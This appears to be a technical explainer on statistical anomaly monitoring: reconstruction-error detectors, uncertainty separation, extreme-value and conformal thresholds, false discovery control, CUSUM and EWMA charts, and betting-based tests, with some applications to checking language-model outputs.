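One example is a factory that is busy on weekdays and idle at weekends. The autoencoder reconstructs the complicated weekday readings poorly, which causes false alarms. A little activity on a Sunday would be suspicious, but the monitor misses it because it is easy to reconstruct. The same problem occurs with handwritten digits, where a reconstruction error of 0.06 is high for a 1 but low for an 8.

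To correct for this, Goodge and colleagues find the training cases with the most similar codes and subtract their median error from the new case's error. They then add a second score for how isolated the code is. With nine digits as normal data and the tenth as the anomaly, the method's average AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.80 and 0.84 for two ordinary kinds of autoencoder. The gain isn't due to the noise correction alone, because the isolation score generally performed better than the correction in this type of test.

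The method also depends heavily on clean training data. When anomalies made up 1% of the training set, its AUROC in the same test fell to 0.52, close to chance. Comparing each case with 500 neighbours instead of 10 raised it only to 0.69. Even a few anomalies among the neighbours can make a large error look ordinary in that region and the anomalies' codes look less isolated.

### Measuring the same case again

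Sometimes a monitor can simply take the measurement again. If the noise in each reading is independent with standard deviation σ, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. A persistent cause that shifts every reading by δ shifts the average by δ too. The Z-value of the average is therefore

δ√n / σ,

which grows with n. A shift of 1 unit under noise of 4 units is invisible in one reading, at a quarter of a standard deviation, but reaches 3 standard deviations after 144 readings. Here all the readings concern a single case that stays the same, unlike evidence that builds up over a stream of different cases.

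The grid experiment by Bhaskara and Wang suggests that relying on one reading is harmful. They also tried a bonus for falling error that compared the error just before and just after one update, using the same observation. This single-sample estimate of the noise was so unreliable that the agent's final error was 2.94, worse than the 2.35 from wandering at random. The learned noise floor instead pools information from many visits. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their bonus needs the expected earlier error, because a single earlier error can make real learning look like a loss.

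Averaging removes only noise that varies between readings. If a miscalibrated thermometer always adds two degrees, averaging a thousand readings will give a precise result that is two degrees too high. Repetition shows that a deviation is persistent, but someone still has to check whether it comes from an anomaly in the patient or a fault in the thermometer.

Rerunning a prompt is a useful test for large language models because much of their variation is deliberate. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A strange answer may be an unlikely draw or the model's usual response to that prompt. Running the prompt again in 20 fresh conversations helps show which it is. An answer the model gives 1% of the time has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in those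 runs, while one it gives half the time should appear about ten times.

Twenty clean repeats are weaker evidence than they sound, since a model that misbehaves on 14% of attempts would still pass about one time in 20. A rare answer may also matter a great deal. If a million people send a prompt and one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, about a thousand people receive a dangerous answer. Repetition is useful for estimating how often the behaviour occurs, and the monitor's users have to decide what rate they can accept. Averaging the answers' scores would hide the rare dangerous ones.

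Asking a model the same question repeatedly is uninformative if the software always picks the most probable text, because the answers will be nearly identical. Repetition also doesn't remove noise in the prompt, such as a garbled upload. Varied answers don't necessarily show that the model is ignorant, since a prompt like "Name a fruit" has many good answers. A question about the date of an obscure battle has only one, and a model that doesn't know it may guess differently each time.

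### When the two uncertainties cannot be separated

Many methods meant to separate the two uncertainties compare several models, or several random versions of one model. If two classifiers both give a picture a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog, the uncertainty is aleatoric under the usual formula. If one is certain the picture is a cat and the other is certain it is a dog, the uncertainty is epistemic by the same formula. The average prediction is the same in both cases, but the models disagree only in the second.

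In practice the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 on the ImageNet photographs for all the methods of this type that it tested, where 1 would mean that both estimates rank the pictures identically. Some correlation may be unavoidable in those data, because a picture can be both ambiguous and unfamiliar. But *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) finds that neither of two standard methods separates the uncertainties. According to that paper, strict regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions during training, may cause a model's lack of knowledge to be measured as noise in the data.

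A monitor that divides the prediction error by the expected noise can miss an anomaly if the noise estimate is too high. Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty are unreliable on data unlike the training data, which is where they matter most for monitoring. Suppose an anomaly is 12 units from the prediction and the true noise is 2 units, so it should score 6. If the unfamiliar input triples the network's noise estimate to 6 units, the score falls to 2 and the monitor raises no alarm. Reporting the uncertainty about the noise separately, as Bindini and colleagues do, at least warns the user that the noise estimate may be wrong.

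A poor model can also make regular data look random. If the factory uses 100 units of electricity each weekday and none at weekends, a monitor that has the day of the week as an input can predict usage perfectly. Without that input, it has only an average of 71 and a standard deviation of 45, so a Sunday reading of 60 looks ordinary. In the maze study, Burda and colleagues similarly note that agents can get stuck on anything a weak model can't predict, even if nothing about it is random.

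Bhaskara and Wang's noise floor includes whatever their particular model could never learn. They consider this an advantage, since an agent shouldn't spend time on what it can't learn. But a monitor that uses this floor can miss anomalies wherever the model usually predicts badly. Whether error counts as "aleatoric" therefore depends on the model and the information it receives, and what looks like pure noise may become predictable when someone adds a column to the data.

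Finally, some anomalies are changes in the noise itself. A worn bearing may vibrate more while its average position stays the same, and a stuck sensor varies too little. Averaging repeated readings removes most of the evidence. If the noise's standard deviation doubles, the average of 50 readings still has only about a 13% chance of being more than 3 of its usual standard deviations from normal. The change is much easier to detect in the spread of the readings, because with bell-curve noise the squares of 50 Z-values normally add up to about 50, give or take 10, but add up to about 200 when the standard deviation doubles.

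To detect such changes, a monitor must compare the spread with a fixed record of normal behaviour. If it keeps updating its estimate of the noise from recent readings, it will gradually treat the worn bearing's vibration as normal. The same comparison works for a language model's repeated answers. If a model used to answer a prompt in many ways and now always gives the same reply, it has changed, even if that reply would not have stood out among the old ones.

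## How can a threshold guarantee a limit on false alarms?

An anomaly score needs a threshold before it can flag anything, whether the score comes from a density, a prediction error or the spread of repeated readings. The rule of thumb for the Z-value, three standard deviations above the average, is also used for other scores. *FourStat* (2026), which presents a time-series detector, includes it among its thresholding methods. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of normal cases exceed this threshold.

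Many anomaly scores don't follow a bell curve, even when the noise does. Suppose a monitor's prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is the squared error. The scores then average 1 with a standard deviation of 1.41, so the three-standard-deviation rule puts the threshold at 5.24. About 2.2% of normal cases exceed that, 16 times the share expected if the scores followed a bell curve. Without any assumption about the shape, one can prove only that no more than 10% of cases lie at least three standard deviations above the average, which is too weak to be useful.

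The rule also fails when each case consists of many measurements. Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, studied a monitor that sorts normal data into clusters and counts how many recent readings lie more than three standard deviations from every cluster. As with the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, normal readings with d measurements lie about √d standard deviations from the centre. With 36 measurements, practically all normal readings are outside the limit, and the monitor's AUROC was exactly 0.50. Asadi replaced the 3 with the radius that should contain 99% of Gaussian readings, which raised the AUROC to 1.00. With 64 measurements, that radius is 9.7, and using it raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.89.

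For a false-alarm rate of 1%, a simple way to set the threshold without assuming a shape for the score distribution is to sort the scores of some normal cases and use their 99th percentile. But if the limit is one false alarm per 10,000 normal cases, 1,000 scores are too few to set the threshold, because the right value probably lies above all of them.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory estimates how often values beyond the recorded range will occur. In *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) trace the theory to the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Scientists then had to work out how high to build dikes so that waves would almost never exceed them. Siffer and colleagues treat an anomaly threshold like the height of a dike.

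The method relies on a theorem about tails. For almost any common distribution of scores, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level u come closer to following a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises. This distribution has a scale s and a shape γ. The shape is positive for heavy tails, zero for tails that fall off exponentially and negative for tails that end at a maximum value.

Suppose N of n normal scores exceed u. The estimated probability that a new score exceeds some higher value z is the share above u multiplied by the chance of going on to exceed z:

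(N/n) · (1 + γ(z − u)/s)^(−1/γ).

Setting this equal to the desired false-alarm rate q and solving for z gives the threshold

z = u + (s/γ) · ((qn/N)^(−γ) − 1).

Siffer and colleagues typically start with about 1,000 values and set u at the 98th percentile, which leaves 20 excesses. If q is 1 in 10,000 and s is 1, the threshold is 3.3 units above u for a shape of −0.2, 5.3 for a shape of 0, and 9.4 for a shape of 0.2. An estimate of the shape from 20 excesses has a standard error of about 0.2, so it is hard to tell the three shapes apart from the data. The estimate becomes more reliable as more scores arrive, and Siffer and colleagues' algorithm updates the threshold after each new excess that it does not flag.

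If u is too low, the excesses don't follow the theoretical curve, and if it is too high, there are too few to fit. Statisticians have tried to automate the choice of u by testing how well the curve fits at a series of levels. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) describes one such procedure that does well in simulations, although its rule for limiting false positives has no theoretical guarantee in this setting.

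In one test, Siffer and colleagues monitored the share of network packets that request a new connection, because attackers send many of these when looking for weak points. They calibrated the monitor on 1,000 windows of 50 milliseconds from one day and ran it on the next day's traffic with q set to 1 in 10,000. The monitor caught 86% of the malicious traffic with just under 4% false positives. The 4% is compatible with the target because q applies to windows, and flagging a window meant flagging all the traffic in it.

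The theory assumes that the values are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change. A second version of the algorithm allows for slow change by subtracting a moving average of recent normal values. Its upper threshold stayed too high on a satellite's magnetic field measurements after the signal's behavior changed, because the algorithm kept all the earlier peaks.

Asadi measured how close such thresholds come to their targets, using one density model on seven public datasets.

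| Dataset | Measurements per case | False-alarm rate, target 1% | False-alarm rate, target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| Email traffic | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| Space shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% |
| Pen strokes | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% |
| Satellite images | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% |
| Scanned digits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% |

The results were good up to 16 measurements, but for scanned digits the stricter threshold produced 12 times as many false alarms as intended. Asadi blames the density model, which becomes less accurate in high dimensions. Asadi probably made this worse by fitting the tail to the scores of the model's training cases. A model usually fits these better than new cases, so new normal cases get higher scores. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls an extreme-value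 threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee", and recommends checking it on held-out data.

### Conformal p-values

A monitor can have a real guarantee if it uses only the ranks of the scores and leaves their shape alone. Its builders hold back n normal cases, the calibration set, and train the detector without them. The detector then scores these cases and each new case. The new case's conformal p-value is

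p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

With 99 calibration cases, of which four score at least as high as the new case, p is 5/100, or 0.05.

This p-value is valid because nothing distinguishes a normal new case from the n calibration cases, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 99 calibration cases, p is 0.05 or less only if the new score is among the top five of 100, which happens 5% of the time. In general, p is at most k/(n + 1) with probability k/(n + 1), and ties can only make p larger. A monitor that flags every case with p ≤ α therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most α. The 1 in the numerator counts the new case itself. Without it, a case that outscored the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero, even though a normal case does this with probability 1/(n + 1).

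The argument holds only if the calibration cases and the new normal case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging process are exchangeable, but hourly temperatures are not, because each resembles the one before.

The argument does not depend on how the detector works. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove a closely related guarantee for prediction intervals, which holds even if the model fits the data extremely badly and the dataset is small. A detector that scored every case at random would also keep its false-alarm rate below α, but it would flag anomalies no more often than normal cases. The flow that assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to its own training photographs would give most house numbers large p-values and so fail to flag them,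 but its false-alarm rate would still be below α.

The drawback is that a very low false-alarm rate requires a huge set of normal cases, because with n cases no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Siffer and colleagues criticised an earlier detector for this reason. Extreme value theory can produce a threshold for any false-alarm rate, but only by extrapolating a fitted curve beyond the data.

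### Testing many cases at once

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% will raise about 500 false alarms when it tests 10,000 normal cases. Limiting the false-alarm rate also does not guarantee any level of precision, which depends on the base rate too. Users who have to investigate every flag may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among flagged cases. This share is defined as zero when nothing is flagged.

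The standard method comes from the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, who published it in 1995. Given p-values for m cases and a target α:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with the limit αk/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Flag the k cases with the smallest p-values.

Suppose there are ten cases and the target is 10%, so the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on.

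| Rank k | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7–10 | 0.380 and above | 0.07–0.10 | No | No |

The fourth case misses its own limit, but the procedure flags it because the fifth is within its limit.

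The limit comes from estimating how many flags are false. If the monitor tests m cases and flags every one with a p-value up to t, it will flag at most about mt normal cases by chance. If it flags k cases in total, the share of false alarms is at most about mt/k, and keeping this below α requires t ≤ αk/m. The threshold therefore rises when many cases in the batch have tiny p-values, so that a moderately small one is enough for a flag, and falls when few do.

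As a result, the same case can be flagged in one batch but not in another. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) simulated this with a target of 10% and a detector whose AUROC was 0.99. The procedure flagged a lone anomaly 75% of the time in a batch of 25 cases, but only 45% of the time when they added normal cases to make a batch of 250, even though the anomaly's score and p-value stayed the same. Users therefore have to decide what counts as a batch before they look at the p-values.

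### When the calibration set is too small

The smallest possible p-value can prevent the procedure from flagging anything. With 999 calibration cases, no p-value can be below 0.001. In a batch of 10,000 cases with a target of 10%, the limit for rank k is 0.1k/10,000, which reaches 0.001 only when k is 100. The procedure must therefore flag at least 100 cases or none. It will flag cases if at least 100 of them outscore the entire calibration set. If fewer do, it will flag cases only if a higher rank meets its limit, for example if 200 cases have p-values of 0.002 or less.

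Now suppose the batch contains 50 anomalies so glaring that each outscores every calibration case. About ten of the 9,950 normal cases will do the same by chance, which makes 60, and the procedure flags nothing. Chance supplies the missing 50 less than 1% of the time. A better detector would not help, because the anomalies already have the smallest p-value available. If m₁ is the number of anomalies, they can be sure of reaching the limit on their own only if

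n + 1 ≥ m / (αm₁).

For 50 anomalies, the formula gives 1,999 calibration cases. Splitting the batch into smaller ones doesn't reduce this number if the share of anomalies stays the same. For the monitor with 10 anomalies among a million cases a day, the formula gives 999,999 calibration cases.

Hennhöfer and Preisach calculated the exact effect for 1,000 calibration cases, a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10%. A perfect detector finds every anomaly when the batch contains ten, but its average detection rate (power) is 3.1% when the batch contains five. Engineers can calculate this ceiling before training a detector by assuming a number of anomalies.

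### What a guarantee on average leaves open

All the p-values in a batch are computed from the same calibration set, so they are not independent. If the set happens to contain few high scores, every new case looks more unusual than it should. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) showed in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the correlation between the p-values of any two normal cases is 1/(n + 2). This is tiny for one pair, but its effect grows with the size of the batch.

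Dependence between the p-values can raise the false-alarm rate of Fisher's test, which combines the p-values in a batch to judge whether it contains any anomalies. With three times as many test cases as calibration cases and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate approaches 20.5% for large samples. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps its false discovery rate to at most α times the share of normal cases in the batch. Bates and colleagues proved that the dependence is positive, meaning that the p-values tend to be small together, and earlier work had shown that the procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence.

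However, these guarantees are averages over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn, and a company may be able to afford only one. For a single set of n cases, the actual false-alarm rate at threshold α follows a beta distribution with a relative spread of roughly 1/√(nα). With 999 calibration cases and α at 1%, nine sets in ten give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%. With α at 0.1%, one set in 20 gives a rate of about 0.3% or more, three times the target. A lower target rate therefore requires a larger calibration set to achieve the same relative precision.

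Bates and colleagues also devised a correction that raises each p-value enough to allow for an unlucky calibration set. The corrected p-values have a chosen probability, such as 90%, of being valid at every threshold at once for the particular calibration set used. With 1,000 calibration cases, the correction raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. In the batch of 10,000, the procedure would then flag either no cases or at least about 460.

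Hennhöfer and Preisach measured the correction's effect on eight public datasets with three detectors each. They used 2,000 calibration cases and batches of 100 that each contained five anomalies. Without the correction, the false discovery rate exceeded its 10% target for 37% of calibration sets in the median combination of dataset and detector. The correction reduced the share of calibration sets that exceeded the target to at most 5% in every combination, but the median detection rate fell from 10.3% to 0.7%.

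Even with a good calibration set, controlling the false discovery rate limits the share of false alarms only on average over many batches. A monitor can meet a 10% target if nine batches in ten contain no false alarms and every flag in the tenth is false. The guarantee also no longer holds if an analyst sees too few flags at a 5% target and switches to 10%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems by bounding the actual share of false alarms in the batch at hand.

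The p-values of normal cases depend only on ranks, so the method can simulate their joint behaviour with random numbers, whatever the data or the detector. The simulations give a curve that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, is above the number of normal cases with p-values below t, for every threshold t at once. Dividing the curve's value at a threshold by the number of cases flagged there gives an upper limit on the share of false flags. For example, if the curve allows at most 30 normal cases below 0.01 and the monitor has flagged 120 cases at that threshold, the limit is a quarter. The analyst can look at the limits for all thresholds before choosing one. In the experiments, these limits were considerably tighter than those from earlier methods, which used general inequalities instead of simulation.

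### How many anomalies remain detectable

A monitor that never flags anything satisfies every guarantee described so far. The number of anomalies a monitor detects depends on how many score above nearly all normal cases. AUROC is a poor guide to this because it averages over all false-alarm rates. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two detectors that both had an AUROC of 0.9, using 1,000 calibration cases and batches of 1,000 that contained 50 anomalies. At a 10% target, the first detected 49.5% of the anomalies and the second detected 0.02%. The first gave some anomalies extremely high scores and others ordinary scores, while the second ranked most anomalies fairly high but few at the very top.

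Their tests on real data show the same thing. The table gives results for four of the eight datasets, using the detector with the best AUROC on each dataset and batches of 100 that each contain five anomalies. "Top-tail recall" is the share of anomalies that score above 99.5% of normal cases.

| Dataset | AUROC | Top-tail recall | Detection rate, 100 calibration cases | 250 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
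| Shuttle | 0.998 | 97.8% | 0.8% | 72.2% | 95.8% |
| PageBlocks | 0.971 | 35.9% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 25.0% |
| Pendigits | 0.970 | 20.6% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Satellite | 0.867 | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 33.5% |

With 100 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is too large, so even a perfect detector would find under 3% of anomalies. With 2,000, the detector limits how many anomalies are found. The Satellite detector then finds eight times as many as the Pendigits detector, despite a much lower AUROC. Across all 24 combinations of dataset and detector, the detection rate had a rank correlation of 0.43 with AUROC and 0.92 with top-tail recall. But measuring top-tail recall requires labelled anomalies, and future anomalies may not resemble them.

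*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents nonconform, a free package that makes these methods easy to apply. It adds conformal p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to existing detectors, including ones already in operation. In a demonstration on the Shuttle data, the monitor found 99% of the anomalies and 18% of its flags were false, against a target of 20%, using 1,000 calibration cases. Shuttle is an unusually easy dataset, though, as the table shows.

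The package also has options for users with few normal cases. Some train the detector several times on different parts of the data so that every case can be used for calibration, but their guarantees are weaker or only approximate. Another fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and can produce p-values as small as the user likes. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that this option guarantees neither valid p-values nor a limit on the false discovery rate. Much like extreme value theory, it gives up guarantees to get smaller p-values.

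### Drift, contamination and relevance

The guarantees fail when normal data stop resembling the calibration set. If the scores of normal data follow a bell curve and all rise by half a standard deviation, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate gives a rate of 3.4%. When Hennhöfer and Preisach shifted the test data strongly, the median false discovery rate reached about 25% against a target of 10%. Under a milder shift, it rarely went clearly above the target.

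A known remedy gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new data. It requires an estimate of how the data have shifted, and it can't help with kinds of normal cases that are missing from the calibration set. It also reduces detection. Under the milder shift, the median detection rate fell from 9.9% without weights to 5.2% with estimated weights. Drift is often harmless, but a conformal p-value can't show whether a particular drift is harmless.

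Undetected anomalies in the calibration set mostly cause misses. Suppose ten of 999 calibration cases are anomalies that outscore all the normal ones. A new anomaly of the same kind is then equally likely to take any of the top 11 ranks, so its p-value averages 0.006 instead of 0.001. Attackers can exploit this weakness in monitors that keep updating their reference data. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019) describes an intruder who feeds such a monitor false readings, each within the accepted range, until the threshold has moved far enough to hide the real attack.

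Cleaning the calibration set too eagerly, by contrast, causes extra false alarms. If staff remove the strangest 1% of normal cases because they look like anomalies, at least 1% of later normal cases will score higher than everything that remains. If 999 cases remain, each of those later cases gets a p-value of 0.001, though only 0.1% of normal cases should get one that low.

A small p-value also doesn't show that a case matters. When anomalies are rare, most cases with a p-value of 0.001 are still normal. Under the theory, a flag is also correct whenever the case comes from a different process than the calibration set, so flags on the harmless new server protocol would count as true discoveries. A monitor could therefore keep its false discovery rate at 10% while nearly all its flags were false alarms to the people reading them.

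### Limits on misses

The same ranking argument can limit misses if the builders have examples of anomalies. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) applied it to two small neural networks that detect fire and smoke in camera images. At the common fixed threshold of 0.5, one network missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Sandireddy instead took n calibration images, all showing fire or smoke, sorted their scores from low to high, and set the threshold at the score with rank α(n + 1), rounded down. The score of a new image of the same kind is equally likely to take any rank, so it falls below the threshold with probability at most α.

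Over 200 random splits of the test images, the average miss rate met its target in every setting. Because the threshold was set to limit misses, the false-alarm rate depended on the detector. For a miss target of 5%, it was between 1.2% and 3.0%, depending on the network and on how Sandireddy combined several detections in one image. For a target of 1%, it was between 6.7% and 21.9%. Some fires, such as a tiny one on the horizon, had a score of zero, and a threshold low enough to catch them would flag every image.

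The limit applied to fire and smoke images combined. At the 5% target, both networks missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, which is often the first sign of a fire, but a lower miss rate on the easier images with flames offset this. The builders of a monitor for unknown kinds of anomaly have no way to set a limit on misses, because they have no examples to rank.

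## How can weak evidence be combined over time?

The limits on false alarms described so far apply to one case or one batch. Most monitors test a stream again with every new reading, so the chance of a false alarm grows over time. Evidence of a small, lasting change also accumulates because the change affects every reading, just as evidence accumulates when a monitor measures one case repeatedly.

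### Repeated looks

If a test has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent looks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies this to monitors that check a language model several times during one task. With a 5% false-alarm rate per look, the chance of a false alarm is 22.6% over 5 looks, 40.1% over 10 and 64.2% over 20. However small p is, the chance approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. If the looks are not independent, the chance can range from p, when all the false alarms coincide, to np, when none do.

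Pooling the data does not by itself prevent false alarms. Suppose a monitor averages all the readings so far, computes the average's Z-value after each new reading, and raises an alarm if it passes 3. Even if nothing changes, the Z-value is certain to pass 3 eventually. Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) cite a famous psychology experiment on "power posing" whose lead author later disowned the conclusion, partly because the team had checked the effect after each small group of participants.

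### Run length and delay

A monitor with a fixed test will eventually raise a false alarm, even if nothing changes. The average run length is the average number of readings before that happens. The detection delay is the number of readings between a real change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold increases both.

The Shewhart chart usually raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from the average in either direction. With bell-curve noise, this happens to 0.27% of normal readings, so the average run length, the mean number of readings up to a false alarm, is 1/0.0027, or 370. Run lengths vary widely, and the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 readings is 24%. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, 2.3% of readings fall outside the limits, and the chart takes an average of 44 readings to raise an alarm. The chart tests each reading separately,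 so a long series of slightly high readings does not trigger an alarm if each one is within the limits.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a chart with a memory, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It converts each reading to a Z-value y and updates a running sum:

C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + y_i − k).

The sum starts at 0, and the chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h. On normal data, each step lowers the sum by k on average, so it keeps returning to 0. If the data's average rises by more than k, the sum tends to climb. A second sum detects falls in the same way.

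The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The first seven of 15 simulated readings average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth reading on, the average is about 1.3 standard deviations higher.

| Reading | Value | Z-value y | Running sum C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.491 | 0.498 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 59.762 | 1.952 | 1.593 |
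| 9 | 59.462 | 1.892 | 2.985 |
| 10 | 59.302 | 1.860 | 4.346 |
| 11 | 55.679 | 1.136 | 4.982 |
| 12 | 57.155 | 1.431 | 5.913 |

At the ninth reading, for instance, the sum is 1.593 + 1.892 − 0.5 = 2.985. It passes 5 at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the shift. A Shewhart chart raises no alarm, because no reading is three standard deviations from 50. The highest of the 15 readings, 2.14 standard deviations above 50, came before the shift.

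The best value of k depends on the size of shift that the engineers want to catch. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends half that size. The reason is that CUSUM is really adding up likelihood ratios. If a shift of δ standard deviations moves a bell curve, the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old densities at y is

δy − δ²/2 = δ(y − δ/2),

which is proportional to y − k when k = δ/2. The sum therefore measures how strongly recent readings favour a shift, and it restarts whenever they favour no shift. Other kinds of change need only a different pair of densities. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this general form to find the step at which a language model's reasoning moves from uncertainty to confidence.

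A third chart, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), gives the newest reading a weight of λ and multiplies the weights of all earlier readings by 1 − λ. The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm, with λ set to 0.4.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38.0 | 58.5 |
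| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in about a quarter of the time a Shewhart chart takes, even though it raises false alarms less often. For shifts of three standard deviations or more, the Shewhart chart is faster, because it usually needs only one reading, while CUSUM may need a second or third. Engineers often run both charts together, though they then get false alarms from both.

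Setting k = δ/2 gives the shortest average delay of any chart with the same run length when the change occurs at the worst moment for detection. Bourazas omits this condition, which makes the claim too strong. If the shift is already present when monitoring starts, as after a failed repair, an engineer can shorten the delay by starting the sum at 2.5 instead of 0. This cuts the average delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.4 readings, while the average run length falls only from 465 to 430.

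These figures assume that the engineers know the true average and standard deviation. A chart that accumulates weak evidence of a change also accumulates small errors in its baseline. If the engineers' estimate of the average is wrong by half a standard deviation, CUSUM will raise a false alarm about every 38 readings, compared with about every 155 for the Shewhart chart.

### Several alarms in a row

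A simpler way to use several readings is to act only after three alarms in a row. If noise triggers an alarm on 1% of readings and the readings are independent, it will trigger all three alarms in one of every million runs of three readings. But noise often lasts longer than one reading, as when a busy hour raises every measurement of server traffic. Suppose the readings follow a bell curve and each depends on the one before. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, noise will trigger all three alarms in about one of every 5,400 runs. With a correlation of 0.9, it will do so in about one of every 300, over 3,000 times as often as with independent readings.

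The rule is also slow. A one-standard-deviation shift puts only 9.2% of readings over the 1% threshold, so with independent noise, three in a row take about 1,400 readings on average. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM chart with the same average time between false alarms, about a million readings, would detect the shift in about 24. The rule is slower because it ignores the size of each reading beyond whether it crosses the threshold, and restarts its count whenever one doesn't.

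Correlated noise also makes CUSUM less reliable. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, the sum of many readings has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. Engineers can apply either method to the errors of a model that predicts each reading from the previous ones, which removes much of the correlation if the model is good. They can also set the limit by running the whole rule on long stretches of normal data and counting the false alarms.

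### Testing by betting

Some users want to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One method tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and cannot borrow. The bets are fair, so if nothing has changed, the expected capital after each reading equals the capital before it. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and one that starts at 1 and never goes below 0 is a test martingale. A large capital is evidence that something has changed.

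If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching c. No stopping rule makes fair bets profitable on average, so the expected final capital is at most 1. It is also at least c times the chance of reaching c, so that chance cannot exceed 1/c. A monitor that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

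In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) combine weak evidence by betting on conformal p-values. Their monitor ranks each new case among all the cases so far, instead of against a fixed calibration set, and breaks ties at random. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One of their bets multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 when the cases are exchangeable. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. A single p-value of 0.1 would be unremarkable, but 14 in a row turn a capital of 1 into 111. The full method, a conformal test martingale, divides the capital between bets on low p-values, bets on high ones and no bet.

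They tested it on models trained to predict the quality of white wines. They gave the monitor 1,000 more white wines and then 1,000 red ones, with an alarm set to go off when its capital reached 100. When the monitor used a neural network's errors, the median delay was 55 red wines. The delay rose to 88 when the score ignored whether the prediction was too high or too low. With another kind of model and a score that also ignored the direction of the error, the median was 720, and at least a quarter of the runs ended without an alarm. One cause of such failures is that the monitor ranks new wines against a record that includes the earlier red ones, so red wines gradually stop looking unusual.

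### The price of being valid at any time

Statisticians call such a test valid at any time because the 1/c limit covers all the checks together. The monitor's users can check the test after every reading and stop, or continue longer than planned, for any reason. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) uses this property to look for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in text that a language model is still writing. Each new piece of text adds a little evidence, and the test can stop as soon as there is enough.

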